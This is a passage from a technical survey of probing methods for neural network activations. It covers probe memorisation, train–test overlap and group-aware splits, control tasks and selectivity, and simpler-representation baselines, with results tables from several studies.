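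When n is at most p, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and C(n, p) equals 2ⁿ, so every labelling is separable. At n = 2p, the sum includes exactly half the coefficients, so half the labellings are separable. For example, four points in a plane have 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 separable labellings out of 16. In high dimensions, the separable share drops steeply as n passes 2p. With 5,120 dimensions, a linear probe can fit more than 99% of the labellings of 10,000 points but fewer than 1% of the labellings of 10,500.

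The truth probe discussed below had 2,400 training statements and activations of 5,120 numbers, so n was less than half of p. Every possible labelling of those statements is separable. Without a weight penalty, the probe could reach 100% training accuracy whether the labels were the statements' truth values or the coin tosses. Its training accuracy would therefore not be evidence of what the activations encode. A penalty makes memorising harder, because separating two similar activations with different labels takes large weights.

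A probe that memorises some labels may still have learned a rule. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier on 50 points in 100 dimensions. They drew the points from two clusters and flipped 40% of the labels at random. The classifier first learned to predict the true labels and only later memorised the flipped ones. They prove that the same sequence occurs with large datasets of this kind. Early in training, the correctly labelled majority determines the direction in which the weights move. Once the classifier gets those points right, the flipped ones have the most influence on the weights, and the classifier has enough spare dimensions to fit them too.

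### When memorising pays

Stored labels don't help a probe classify a new item that is unrelated to the training items. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that fit the training data put it on opposite sides. With random labels and fewer training points than dimensions, every new point is ambiguous. With three training points per dimension, very few random labellings are separable, but for those that are, about half of new points are still ambiguous.

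This analysis deliberately ignores that items of one class tend to lie close together and that training favours some boundaries over others. Both matter in practice. A trained probe usually gives similar activations similar outputs, so memorising improves test accuracy when a test item is closely related to a training item with the same label. The related item can be the same word in another sentence, another question about the same person, or a paraphrase.

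Even when every test item is new, its parts may have appeared in training. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, trained linear probes to predict the answers to arithmetic problems from activations. A probe might learn to output 8 whenever one number has a 1 in a certain position and the other has a 7 there. There are only a hundred such pairs of digits, so a modest training set contains them all. According to the paper, a probe that had memorised the pairs for one position could get 50% of the validation problems right without detecting any answer computed by the network. The paper therefore also used the logit lens, which applies the network's own output weights to its inner activations and cannot memorise anything because it involves no training.

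### Measuring memorisation with seen and unseen words

Word-level probes are especially prone to this problem because any two large sets of sentences share most of their common words, and an activation computed in context still strongly encodes which word it belongs to. Bisazza and Tump showed in 2018 that a probe could predict even a random, meaningless property of words with high accuracy when the same words appeared in the training and test sets.

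Scoring the probe only on test words that never occurred in training would remove the overlap, but it would leave an unrepresentative sample of mostly rare names and technical terms, because common words occur in almost any training set. Comparing accuracy on seen and unseen words wouldn't isolate memorisation either, because rare words may be harder for other reasons.

Rosa, Musil and Mareček (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, estimate how much a probe has memorised by comparing its accuracy on seen and unseen words. They split the training sentences at random into two halves and train the probe on one. "Seen" words occur only in that half, and "unseen" words occur only in the other. Because the split is random, the two sets of words are about equally rare. The estimate is the probe's accuracy on seen words minus its accuracy on unseen words,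 both measured on a separate test set. Control tasks also measure memorisation, but they give words random labels, while this method keeps the real ones.

They tried it on a network that translates Czech into English, with probes for part of speech. Some probes read the network's fixed vector for each word, and others read the context-dependent vectors its encoder outputs. The table gives percentage accuracy on seen and unseen words, averaged over ten random splits.

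| Vectors | Probe | 50 training sentences | 1,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In context | Linear | 90.5 / 87.3 | 94.7 / 93.9 | 95.8 / 95.9 |
| In context | One hidden layer | 97.7 / 93.3 | 96.8 / 94.9 | 97.7 / 96.1 |
| Fixed | Linear | 98.5 / 74.3 | 97.0 / 82.8 | 93.5 / 88.0 |
| Fixed | One hidden layer | 98.5 / 76.6 | 97.7 / 89.8 | 98.4 / 94.2 |

Memorisation is worst for fixed vectors, because a repeated word has the same vector in training and test. With 50 training sentences, the linear probe loses 24 points of accuracy on unseen words. More training data shrinks the gap by raising accuracy on unseen words and lowering it on seen words. Cover's count would lead us to expect the drop on seen words, because 30,000 sentences contain far more distinct words than 50 do, probably too many for a linear probe to store a separate label for each.

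Rosa and colleagues write that the stronger classifier memorises more. Their results support this for contextual vectors, but the linear probe has the larger gap between seen and unseen words at every training size when the vectors are fixed. With fixed vectors, the hidden layer helps most on unseen words, presumably because it can use part-of-speech information that a linear probe cannot.

For the linear probe on vectors in context, the gap disappears with 30,000 sentences. This is reassuring, but the method counts every inflected form as a separate word. Czech nouns have many forms, so even when a form is "unseen", the probe may have memorised the label of other forms of the same noun.

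The method is also biased towards rare words. A word that occurs in m training sentences appears only in the unlearned half with a probability of about (1/2)^m. This is 25% for a word in two sentences and 0.1% for a word in ten, so the method effectively excludes very common words.

Bisazza and Tump used an alternative that tests more of the common words. They split the vocabulary in half at random, trained the probe only on activations of words in one half, tested it only on words in the other, and averaged the results over several splits. Sentences in this word-disjoint split can still contain words from both halves, and Rosa and colleagues point out that a training word's activation may then carry information about the test words around it. This leak is probably small, because the probe never received labels for those test words.

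### Why a probe can score below chance

On a balanced yes/no property, a probe that has learned nothing should score about 50%. In the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) reported accuracy below 50% for probes that classified statements as true or false. This happened on a copy of Llama-2-13B with shuffled weights, which Marks also probed as a control because shuffling destroys what the network has learned. The data were 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negations, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar." Marks trained the probes on a random 80% of each set, 2,400 statements in all.

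A commenter asked how this was possible, since a probe trained on noise should at worst settle on the more common label. Marks answered that the training and test sets were not independent. For example, a dataset might have ten statements that mention India, five true and five false. If all five true statements and three of the false ones go into training, a probe that fits the training data may learn to associate "India" with "true". It would then get both test statements wrong, because the two left over are false. Any imbalance between true and false statements about a country in the training set is reversed in the test set.

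An extreme version needs no network. Given 50 true and 50 false statements, a classifier predicts each statement's label as the majority label of the other 99. If the held-out statement is true, the rest contain 49 true and 50 false statements, so the classifier predicts "false". The reverse happens when the held-out statement is false, so accuracy is 0%.

Marks introduced the balance that causes this as a precaution. China has many large cities, so a probe could otherwise have used the word "China" as a sign that a statement is true. The balance removed such correlations from the dataset as a whole, but the random split brought them back with opposite signs in the two halves.

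The pairs can do even more damage than the country names. If the two sets of statements are split independently, 80% of the test statements have their negation in the training set, with nearly the same words and the opposite label. A probe that gave each test statement the label of its negation, and guessed when the negation was not in the training set, would be wrong on that 80% and right on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 10%.

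Yen (2026) measured this effect in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*. The probe had to detect whether a passage contradicts what a language model already knows. Each example came in two versions, one with the original answer and one with another name in its place. When Yen split the versions at random between training and test sets, the probe at layer 8 was 24% accurate. When both versions of each example were kept in the same set, it was 56% accurate. The activations at that layer evidently carry little information about the conflict, so under the random split the probe mostly matched test passages to their near-copies, which had the opposite label. At layer 20, with the versions kept together, accuracy averaged 88%.

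Overlap between training and test items can raise a probe's score when the related items have the same label, and lower it when they have opposite labels. In a dataset with both paraphrases and negations, these two errors could partly cancel and produce an unremarkable score.

Another commenter suggested drawing the training and test sets separately from the full dataset, with replacement. This makes the two sets independent, but some statements then occur in both, which favours a probe that memorises. A better fix is to keep each statement and its negation in the same set. Every country then has as many true as false statements in training, so its name doesn't predict whether a statement is true, and no test statement has a near-copy in the training set.

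### Facts stored in the network, facts stored in the probe

Memorisation by the probe is easy to confuse with memorisation by the network. A language model can only have learned Lyon's location from text, and a network that stores this fact does encode information about individual items. The probe's result is misleading only if the network represents just the name and the probe has memorised the location that goes with it. Whether the network has learned a rule that extends to items absent from its training data is a separate question.

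Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, adapted a task from child psychology to study this question. Children learn that balls are round, and later that objects with the same name generally have the same shape. Cacioli trained small language models on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." The shape word, "mundi", is the same for every blicket, while the colour and texture words vary. The sentences used 32 nouns and ten shapes.

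A linear probe at the sixth layer identified the correct shape for trained nouns with 99.2% accuracy, compared with 11.5% when the labels were shuffled. Given a choice between two shapes, the models always picked the right one for trained nouns. For new nouns, they picked the assigned shape 51% to 52% of the time, which is about chance.

Cacioli concludes from the test with shuffled labels that the networks encode each noun's shape, not just which noun it is. Whether this follows depends on how the labels were shuffled. The probe's 80 items shared 32 nouns, so with random folds many nouns would occur in both training and test. If shuffling gave different shapes to items with the same noun, a probe could not have learned one shape per noun, and the shuffled score had to be near chance whatever the activations encode. Giving each noun one random shape throughout would have been a fairer comparison.

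Holding out nouns would test this more directly. With about three nouns per shape, a probe could learn "mundi" from two of them and be tested on the third. The probe would succeed if the network has a common direction for that shape and fail if the activations only identify the noun. Because the network has learned the third noun but the probe has not, the test would separate the network's memory from the probe's.

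The result on new nouns is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had no information about which shape a new noun had. Even a child who had fully grasped the rule could only guess. In a more informative second test, Cacioli first gave the models a sentence with a new noun and its shape, then asked about that noun. The correct shape moved up from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28 among the candidates. But it moved up almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the models were not linking the shape to the noun.

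Part of the reason is that training had never adjusted the vectors for the new nouns, so the models could not tell these nouns apart and could hardly apply a rule about nouns to them. Their activations were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. When Cacioli replaced the new nouns' input vectors with those of trained nouns, the similarity fell to 0.735.

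The experiment shows that a probe score of 99.2% on trained nouns is compatible with chance performance on new ones. The probe was never tested on a new noun, and a list of 32 stored shapes would have been enough for its score. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the models had learned that shape goes with the name.

### Grouping items before the split

Researchers can prevent most of this overlap by deciding, before they split the data, what a probe could recognise and reuse. For part of speech this is the word, preferably with all its inflected forms, and for questions about scientists it is the person. They can then keep all examples that share a word or person on the same side of the split, along with all edited versions of the same original, such as paraphrases, translations, negations and copies with a name swapped.

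Items often overlap in more than one way. For example, "Lyon is in France" shares a city with one statement and a country with another. The strict solution is to link all items that share anything and keep each linked cluster on the same side of the train-test split, but in a dataset of cities and countries this can leave a single cluster containing everything. The researcher can instead keep only statements about the same city together, which prevents the probe from reusing facts about cities, and balance true and false statements for each country within the training set, so that the country's name alone doesn't predict the label. For arithmetic problems, no split solves the problem because every digit pair recurs, so it is useful to check the probe's results against a method that needs no training, such as the logit lens.

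The split needs checking afterwards, because the same entity can appear under different names. *IRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for identifying people and other entities from first-person reminiscences, assigned every entity to one of three sets and confirmed that none appeared in more than one. But checks by exact spelling can miss a lot. The benchmark also searched its texts for the names and aliases of the entities they were supposed to conceal, and removed 25 of 25,161 texts. A language model using a broader definition of giveaways flagged 34 of 500 test texts.

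The same grouping has to apply wherever the researcher holds out data, including the folds used to choose a layer or penalty strength. Otherwise the choice will favour settings that help the probe memorise. Grouping also matters for error bars, so Yen resampled whole entities when computing confidence intervals.

Running the random split as well takes little extra work, and the difference between the two scores gives a rough estimate of how much the overlap raised the random-split score. A small difference does not rule out a group shortcut, because a split by city still leaves cities from the same country in both the training and test sets.

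## Control tasks and selectivity

Keeping related items on the same side of a split stops a probe from reusing memorised labels. Hewitt and Liang instead leave the overlap in place and use control tasks to measure how well the same probe can memorise. In a control task, each word has a random label, so the probe can predict the label only by identifying the word and recalling which label it was given.

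### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang built their main control task for part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible tags, such as singular noun and past-tense verb. The method has four steps.

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones, as in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in the training and test sentences alike. If "run" draws "adjective", it is an adjective in both "a morning run" and "they run".
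3. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same activations to predict these random tags.
4. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

They also made a control task for predicting grammatical links, where a probe must pick the word that a given word depends on (an adjective usually depends on its noun). They randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always link to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

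The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model made of recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. Transformers have since replaced such models, so these results now matter more for the method than for the findings about ELMo. The table gives percentages for ELMo's first layer. A bilinear probe scores each pair of words with a single matrix, which makes it the closest equivalent of a linear probe for links between words.

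| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On the real tags, the two part-of-speech probes are almost equally accurate. But the probe with a hidden layer can also learn a meaningless tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo's activations encode part of speech. Hewitt and Liang recommended probes with high accuracy and high selectivity, and also tested ways of limiting a probe's capacity.

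The linear probe's 71.2% is also high, partly because accuracy is measured over word occurrences, and a few hundred common words make up a large share of any English text. A probe that has memorized the tags of those words is already right much of the time.

The control task measures how much a probe can memorise when it has no alternative, so the subtraction doesn't show that 71 points of the score came from memorising and 26 from the network. A probe trained on real tags may rely on memorising much less, so low selectivity doesn't establish where its score came from. The probe may also gain more from memorising than the control suggests. Words with similar activations tend to share a real tag, so a probe needs less capacity to store real tags than random ones. A probe with high selectivity may therefore still have learned each word's usual tag, which would be right for most English words.

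### A ranking that reverses

Researchers had repeatedly found that probes predict part of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and some took this to mean that the first layer represents part of speech better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first).

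Accuracy on the real task differs by 0.6 points between the layers, and accuracy on the control task differs by 6.0 (71.2% and 65.2%), so the reversal comes almost entirely from the random labels. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes there use it to help predict part of speech.

Results from an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's input vectors support this reading. A linear probe on this network was 96.3% accurate, close to the second layer's score, but its selectivity was only 20.6. The control task suggests that the two accuracy scores have different sources, since the probe on the untrained network had easier access to word identity. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer would appear to have learned almost nothing about part of speech.

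This does not establish that the second layer represents part of speech better, because a layer can gain selectivity just by making words harder to identify, without encoding more about grammar. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer is better.

### New items bring the control down to chance

A probe can predict a word's random label only if that word was in its training data. Hewitt and Liang note that control accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If 95% of the test words occurred in training and guessing is right 10% of the time, the maximum is 95.5%.

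When the items are places, people or objects, the test items are usually all new. A probe can't predict the random label of an item that wasn't in its training data, so control accuracy falls to chance, and selectivity is just accuracy on the real task minus chance. Selectivity can't reveal a group shortcut, because assigning each item its own random label also removes the connection between labels and groups.

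On a random split of the 1,000 everyday objects from earlier, the group shortcut and the per-item probe both scored 93%. If a researcher gives each object a random label with the same frequencies as the real labels, a control probe can do no better on the test objects than answer "no" every time, which gives an accuracy of 61%. Both probes therefore have a selectivity of at least 32 points.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues accept the first half of this argument. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), they trained linear probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word, such as the number of p's in "apple". No word appeared in both the training and test sets, so a probe that had memorised words would score at chance. They therefore considered control tasks unnecessary and left them out.

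Datta and colleagues are right about memorised words, but testing on new words does not guarantee their further conclusion, that their results reflect what the activations contain about letters. Long words tend to contain more of every letter, so a probe that detects a word's length would beat chance. A word's ending could also help. If a model splits "happiness" and "sadness" so that both end in the token "ness", a probe can learn that words with this token have at least two s's. In one setting, Datta and colleagues tested single tokens and kept the training and test tokens separate too, which removes the clue from endings but not the one from length.

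When a probe predicts a numerical property, testing it on new items can raise selectivity above the probe's own score. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) probed two Pythia models at 19 points in their training. Some of the probes predicted how common a token or short sequence of tokens is, and were tested only on sequences absent from their training data. The control probes' R² was negative throughout, because their predictions for unseen sequences were worse than always predicting the mean. Subtracting this negative R² from the real probe's R² gave a selectivity higher than the real probe's R² itself.

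### Two controls for groups

A control task can account for groups if its labels follow them. A researcher can give all items in a group the same random label or shuffle the real labels within each group, but these two controls measure different things.

Suppose a dataset has 400 dishes, 100 each of stews, pies, soups and salads, and the property is whether a dish contains meat. 80% of the stews and pies contain meat, as do 20% of the soups and salads. One network encodes only the kind of dish, a second encodes both the kind and whether the dish contains meat, and a third encodes only whether it contains meat. Assume that a linear probe can read without error whatever a network encodes, and that all test dishes are new.

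The per-group control randomly assigns "yes" to two of the four kinds and "no" to the other two, so all stews have the same label, whatever is in them. The within-group control shuffles the labels among the stews, so 80% of them are still labeled "yes", but the label no longer depends on whether a stew contains meat. The table gives the probe's accuracy under each scheme, averaged over all possible assignments for the per-group control.

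| The network encodes | Real labels | Random label per dish | Random label per group | Labels shuffled within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of dish only | 80% | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Kind of dish and meat | 100% | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Meat only | 100% | 50% | 60% | 68% |

When each dish is assigned one random label, the network that does not encode meat has a selectivity of 30 points. A reader unaware of how the scores arose could mistake this for evidence that the network encodes meat.

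The per-group control measures how well a probe can identify the groups and store a label for each. A score of 100% is a warning that the shortcut is available, but it does not show that the probe used it. The network that encodes both kind and meat has a selectivity of zero here, although its probe is right about every dish. A probe that uses only the shortcut has a selectivity of −20, because each kind of dish has a uniform label in the control and a mixture in the real data. With so few groups, the result also depends on which random labels they get. If stews and pies both happen to get "yes", the random labels resemble the real ones, and the network that encodes only meat scores 80% instead of 50%.

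Under the within-group control, the pure shortcut has a selectivity of exactly zero. The shuffled labels preserve everything a probe could gain from the kind of dish, so any advantage on the real labels must come from differences between dishes of the same kind. Selectivity is 20 points for the network that encodes both meat and the kind of dish, and 32 points for the network that encodes only meat. The control probe scores 68% on the meat-only network because meat only partly predicts the kind of dish.

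This control resembles the group-mean baseline but is often a fairer comparison, because the control probe has to decode each item's group from the activations, as the real probe does.

When a control shuffles labels within groups, selectivity can be small even for a good probe, because the groups may already explain most of the variation in the labels. For latitude, even a perfect probe might beat a control shuffled within countries by only 0.04 in R², so the correlation within countries is a more sensitive measure. Neither measure can show whether a probe is detecting provinces instead of latitude itself.

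The labels have to be shuffled separately within the training and test sets. If they were shuffled across both, a surplus of "yes" among the training stews would mean a shortage among the test stews, the same effect that pushed Marks's probes below chance.

A within-group shuffle changes nothing when all the items in a group have the same label. This happens, for example, when the items are recordings of patients and the label is the patient's diagnosis. The researcher can instead shuffle diagnoses between patients, so that all of a patient's recordings still share one label. A control score above chance would then suggest that the probe recognises patients it saw in training.

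### Positions in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas used both group controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). They took activations from a language model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, and inserted them one at a time into a run in which the same model answered the same question directly. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly, and "failed" otherwise. They used a linear probe to predict this label from the activation alone.

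The groups in this case are positions in the chain. Activations from early positions recover the answer more often than those from later positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained one set of control probes with one random label assigned to each position, and another with the real labels shuffled within each position. They trained separate probes for each of 25 reasoning tasks and kept all activations from a question on the same side of the split. The table gives average AUROCs, with selectivity in brackets.

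| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 (0.221) | 0.552 (0.284) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 (0.197) | 0.532 (0.263) |

The control probes with shuffled labels were barely better than chance, so position explains little of the real probes' success. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model. The lowest value was 0.042, for Qwen on questions about causes, where the real probe's AUROC was only 0.524.

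Both control probes can use only position, but the control with one random label per position scores higher. A probe that identified every position exactly would get a perfect score on that control, because all activations at a position share a label. On the shuffled labels, the success rates would limit its accuracy, because recovering and failed activations occur at the same positions.

These results rule out position as the main explanation, but the probe could still be detecting which questions are easy. Each position contains activations from many questions, so shuffling labels within a position also breaks the link between label and question. If most activations from easy questions recover the answer, a probe that detects easy questions would have positive within-position selectivity. Testing on new questions would not prevent this, because they can be easy in the same way. Shuffling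 labels among the activations of each question would control for question difficulty.

A separate experiment suggests that activations within a chain differ in a relevant way. When Mehrafarin and Konstas turned the direct run's last activation towards the average of a question's recovering activations, LLaMA answered 80% of questions correctly, compared with 9% when they turned it towards the average of the failed ones. This result gives little evidence about which difference the probe detects.

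The within-position control also works when a probe is tested on a different task, but the per-position control does not. The per-position control draws random labels for each task's positions separately, so a control probe trained on one task can't be expected to do better than chance on another. Real success rates might carry over, since early positions could do better in every task. They hardly did, because controls trained on shuffled labels had average AUROCs of only 0.518 for LLaMA and 0.507 for Qwen when tested on a different task. Probes trained on the real labels averaged 0.663 and 0.630.

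*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a variant of the control task for networks that track something through a sequence, such as nested brackets. It gives each sequence all the labels from another sequence, in their original order. This preserves how often each label occurs at each position and the order in which labels follow one another. For bracket sequences, average control accuracy stayed between 24.15% and 24.32%, close to the 24.23% achievable from position alone. Probes trained on the real labels reached 100%.

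### Should memorising count against a probe?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reject much of the reasoning behind control tasks. They agree that probing needs controls, but object to random labels and to selectivity as a way of choosing probes.

Their starting point is a definition. Probing, they argue, should estimate the mutual information between a property T and an activation R,

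I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss on the test data estimates the remaining uncertainty, and apart from sampling error it can only overestimate it. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the network encodes a property or the probe has learned the task is a "false dichotomy", because learning the task from the activations is how one measures the information in them.

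A lookup table can solve the control task with no training. It gives each test word its label from the training set, and gives words that are not in the training set the most common label. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues ask why memorising should count against a probe, since knowing a language involves a lot of it. They add that the control does not resemble a natural language task because it removes ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in the control task it always has the same random tag.

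The two sides interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang found that the probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe made this mistake less often. They suspected that the more powerful probe had combined the final "s" and the separate signs of a proper noun into a category that the activations did not contain. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more complex probes make fewer errors overall, so a researcher who uses a simpler one will misread the network more often.

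Place names show the flaw in the argument from mutual information. Lyon's latitude is fixed, so an activation that identifies Lyon removes all uncertainty about its latitude for anyone with an atlas. By this measure, every network that preserves place names, even an untrained one, contains full information about the places' coordinates. Pimentel and colleagues similarly prove that, under a mild assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence itself does.

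Those who object to memorising also overlook the difference between what the network has memorised and what the probe has memorised. Control tasks penalise only memorisation by the probe, because the network cannot have learned random labels from its training text.

Pimentel and colleagues concede that information may be easier to extract from activations than from the sentence, and recommend studying this ease of extraction instead. They say that nobody had properly defined it, and they do not offer a definition. Selectivity is a crude attempt to measure it by comparing how easily a probe learns the real labels with how easily it learns arbitrary ones.

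*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) proposes an alternative to control tasks that keeps the real labels and changes the activations. A "control function" removes the context from an activation, for instance by replacing the activation with a fixed vector for the word, and the researcher measures how much information about the property is lost. The paper shows that this criterion and selectivity have very similar errors if both use the probe's loss instead of its accuracy. Belinkov describes the two as almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

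The practical evidence is hard to interpret because the choice between accuracy and loss seems to matter at least as much as the choice of control. Across English probes, selectivity measured by accuracy had a correlation of only 0.16 with the control-function criterion measured by loss, and of just 0.13 with selectivity measured by loss.

### The control also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. If so, control accuracy should be the same for any network that preserves the words. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) by running the same part-of-speech control on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

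They used a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and prompting, which has no separate classifier. Prompting trains a set of vectors placed in front of the input and takes the answer from the network's own output. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Random weights, real tags | Random weights, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
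| Hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy fell for every method when the network's weights were random, so it depends on the network as well as the probe. The drop was largest for prompting. Prompting's trained vectors influence the computation in every layer, so a trained network can apparently help store the random tags, while one with random weights cannot.

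The two usual checks therefore give conflicting results for prompting. Its selectivity on GPT-2 is 19.8 points, the lowest of the three methods, which would make it the least trustworthy. But on random weights it barely beats always predicting the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it learns very little on its own. Li and colleagues trust the second result.

Their finding changes what the score means but does not invalidate control tasks. Control accuracy measures how easily a given probe can identify words in a given set of activations and attach labels to them. It is reasonable to compare two probes this way on the same activations. Comparing layers or networks is riskier, because selectivity can rise when word identity becomes harder to read, as may have happened in ELMo's second layer.

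For the same reason, negative selectivity does not show that a network fails to encode a property. In the Pythia study, selectivity was below zero at every point in training for two grammatical properties: the distance between two linked words, and the number of links between a word and the root of its sentence. Both properties depend on the whole sentence, while the random labels depended only on the word. Wang and colleagues explain that word identity was easier to read from the activations than either property. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models trained, so the probes were detecting something the models had learned.

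### Whole sentences, and a looser use of the word

Belinkov observes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences. The same word occurs in thousands of sentences, but a sentence rarely occurs twice. If each sentence gets a random label, the probe has no test sentences it can recognise from training, so its accuracy on the control task falls to chance.

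The group controls are a partial answer, because they can assign random labels to units other than words. For sentences, the unit could be the topic, the template used to generate the sentence, or its source document, if the same topics, templates or documents occur in both training and test. But the researcher has to suspect a particular shortcut first.

Many papers give every input its own random label and define selectivity as the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on the random ones. Barez and colleagues describe the method generally, as assigning random labels to inputs, and say that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. When the test items are new, this control only corrects for chance, so a probe that relies on a group shortcut will still show high selectivity.

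Subtracting control accuracy from probe accuracy often makes almost no difference. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), control accuracy stayed near chance everywhere. For one model, the first layer raised probe accuracy by 26.71 percentage points and selectivity by 26.70.

A control task can also be slightly wrong if its random labels don't have the same frequencies as the real ones. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) used a probe to predict the letter of the correct answer to 191 multiple-choice questions about images. Its control task gave each question one of four letters at random, with equal probability. But 71 of the real answers are A, so a probe that always outputs A would be right 37% of the time on the real labels and about 25% on the random ones, a selectivity of 12 points without using the activations. The paper's conclusions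 still hold, because it reports a selectivity of more than 25 points at the position where it finds the answer and under 10 where it does not. Hewitt and Liang avoided the problem by drawing random tags with the same frequencies as the real ones.

*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) shuffles the labels for its control, then divides the difference between the real and control scores by the control score. With a control accuracy of 50%, a real accuracy of 90% gives a selectivity of 0.8. With ten equally common labels and a control accuracy of 10%, the same 90% gives a selectivity of 8. Oneata and colleagues' "F1 selectivity" for object attributes is a different measure. Selectivities from different papers are therefore comparable only if their controls and formulas match.

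Correcting for chance is still worthwhile when chance accuracy is hard to calculate. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports nonlinear probes for the colours of objects in six language models. The probes had the right colour among their ten best guesses at least 82% of the time, but there were only about eight colours, so a probe that had merely learned which answers are common would often succeed too. Control probes did as well as the real ones or better in all six models, scoring 88% in one model where the real probe scored 82%. The paper therefore withdrew the six positive results it would otherwise have reported.

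Even a perfect score with a control at chance may not show what the probe has detected. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), Zare trained linear probes to tell which of two datasets, one Western and one Korean, a brain recording came from. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five networks, and between 0.488 and 0.506 with shuffled labels. The datasets differ in equipment, processing, patients and diagnoses, and any of these could have produced the perfect score. Zare concludes only that a recording's dataset can be identified from the activations.

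## Comparing the model with simpler representations

A control task keeps the activations and changes the labels. Researchers can also keep the real labels and train the same kind of probe on something simpler than activations, such as counts of the words in each text. If the probe scores nearly as well on the simpler input, its score on activations is little evidence about the network's own processing, because only the improvement over the simpler input supports such a claim.

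### How to subtract a baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, write the usual comparison as

Perf(φ) − Perf(B),

where φ is the activation, B is the simpler input and Perf is a probe's score on the test items. The difference measures how much easier the property is to read from the activations. It does not measure extra information, since no layer can add any. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the plain version does, but only the plain version is any use to a reader without the key.

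Plain subtraction can give a network too little credit. Suppose a word's usual part of speech is correct 90% of the time, and a network's activations encode only the exceptions. A probe on fixed word vectors scores 90%, and a probe on these activations might score 20%. The difference is −70 points, although the activations contain exactly what the word vectors lack. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on both inputs together and subtract the score of a probe that has only the baseline:

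Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The zeros replace the activation so that both probes have inputs of the same length. In the example, the combined probe could reach 100%, and the network would get credit for 10 percentage points.

This method helps answer whether ELMo's first layer represents part of speech better than its second, a question Hewitt and Liang left open. With plain subtraction of the input layer, the first layer scored 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. With the combined probe, the scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the first layer's lead came from information already in the input vectors.

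A small difference between the model and a simpler representation may also be due to the property being probed. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fixed word vectors in eleven languages and found that BERT's activations gave more information about part of speech in only five. They concluded that part of speech is a poor property to probe, because few words are ambiguous enough to need context.

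### Five baselines

The table lists the common baselines in order of how much they share with a trained network or how much they can compute. Their scores follow this order only roughly.

| Input to the probe | What it contains | What a clear win for the activations rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Which words each text contains | Particular words give the label away |
| Averaged static embeddings | Which words tend to occur together | Fixed word associations are enough, without order or context |
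| The network's input layer | The vectors the network learned for its tokens | The network's vocabulary is enough, without its later layers |
| An untrained copy | The same architecture with random weights | The architecture is enough, without learning |
| Random features | Many random nonlinear functions of the input | Any rich enough transformation of the input would do |

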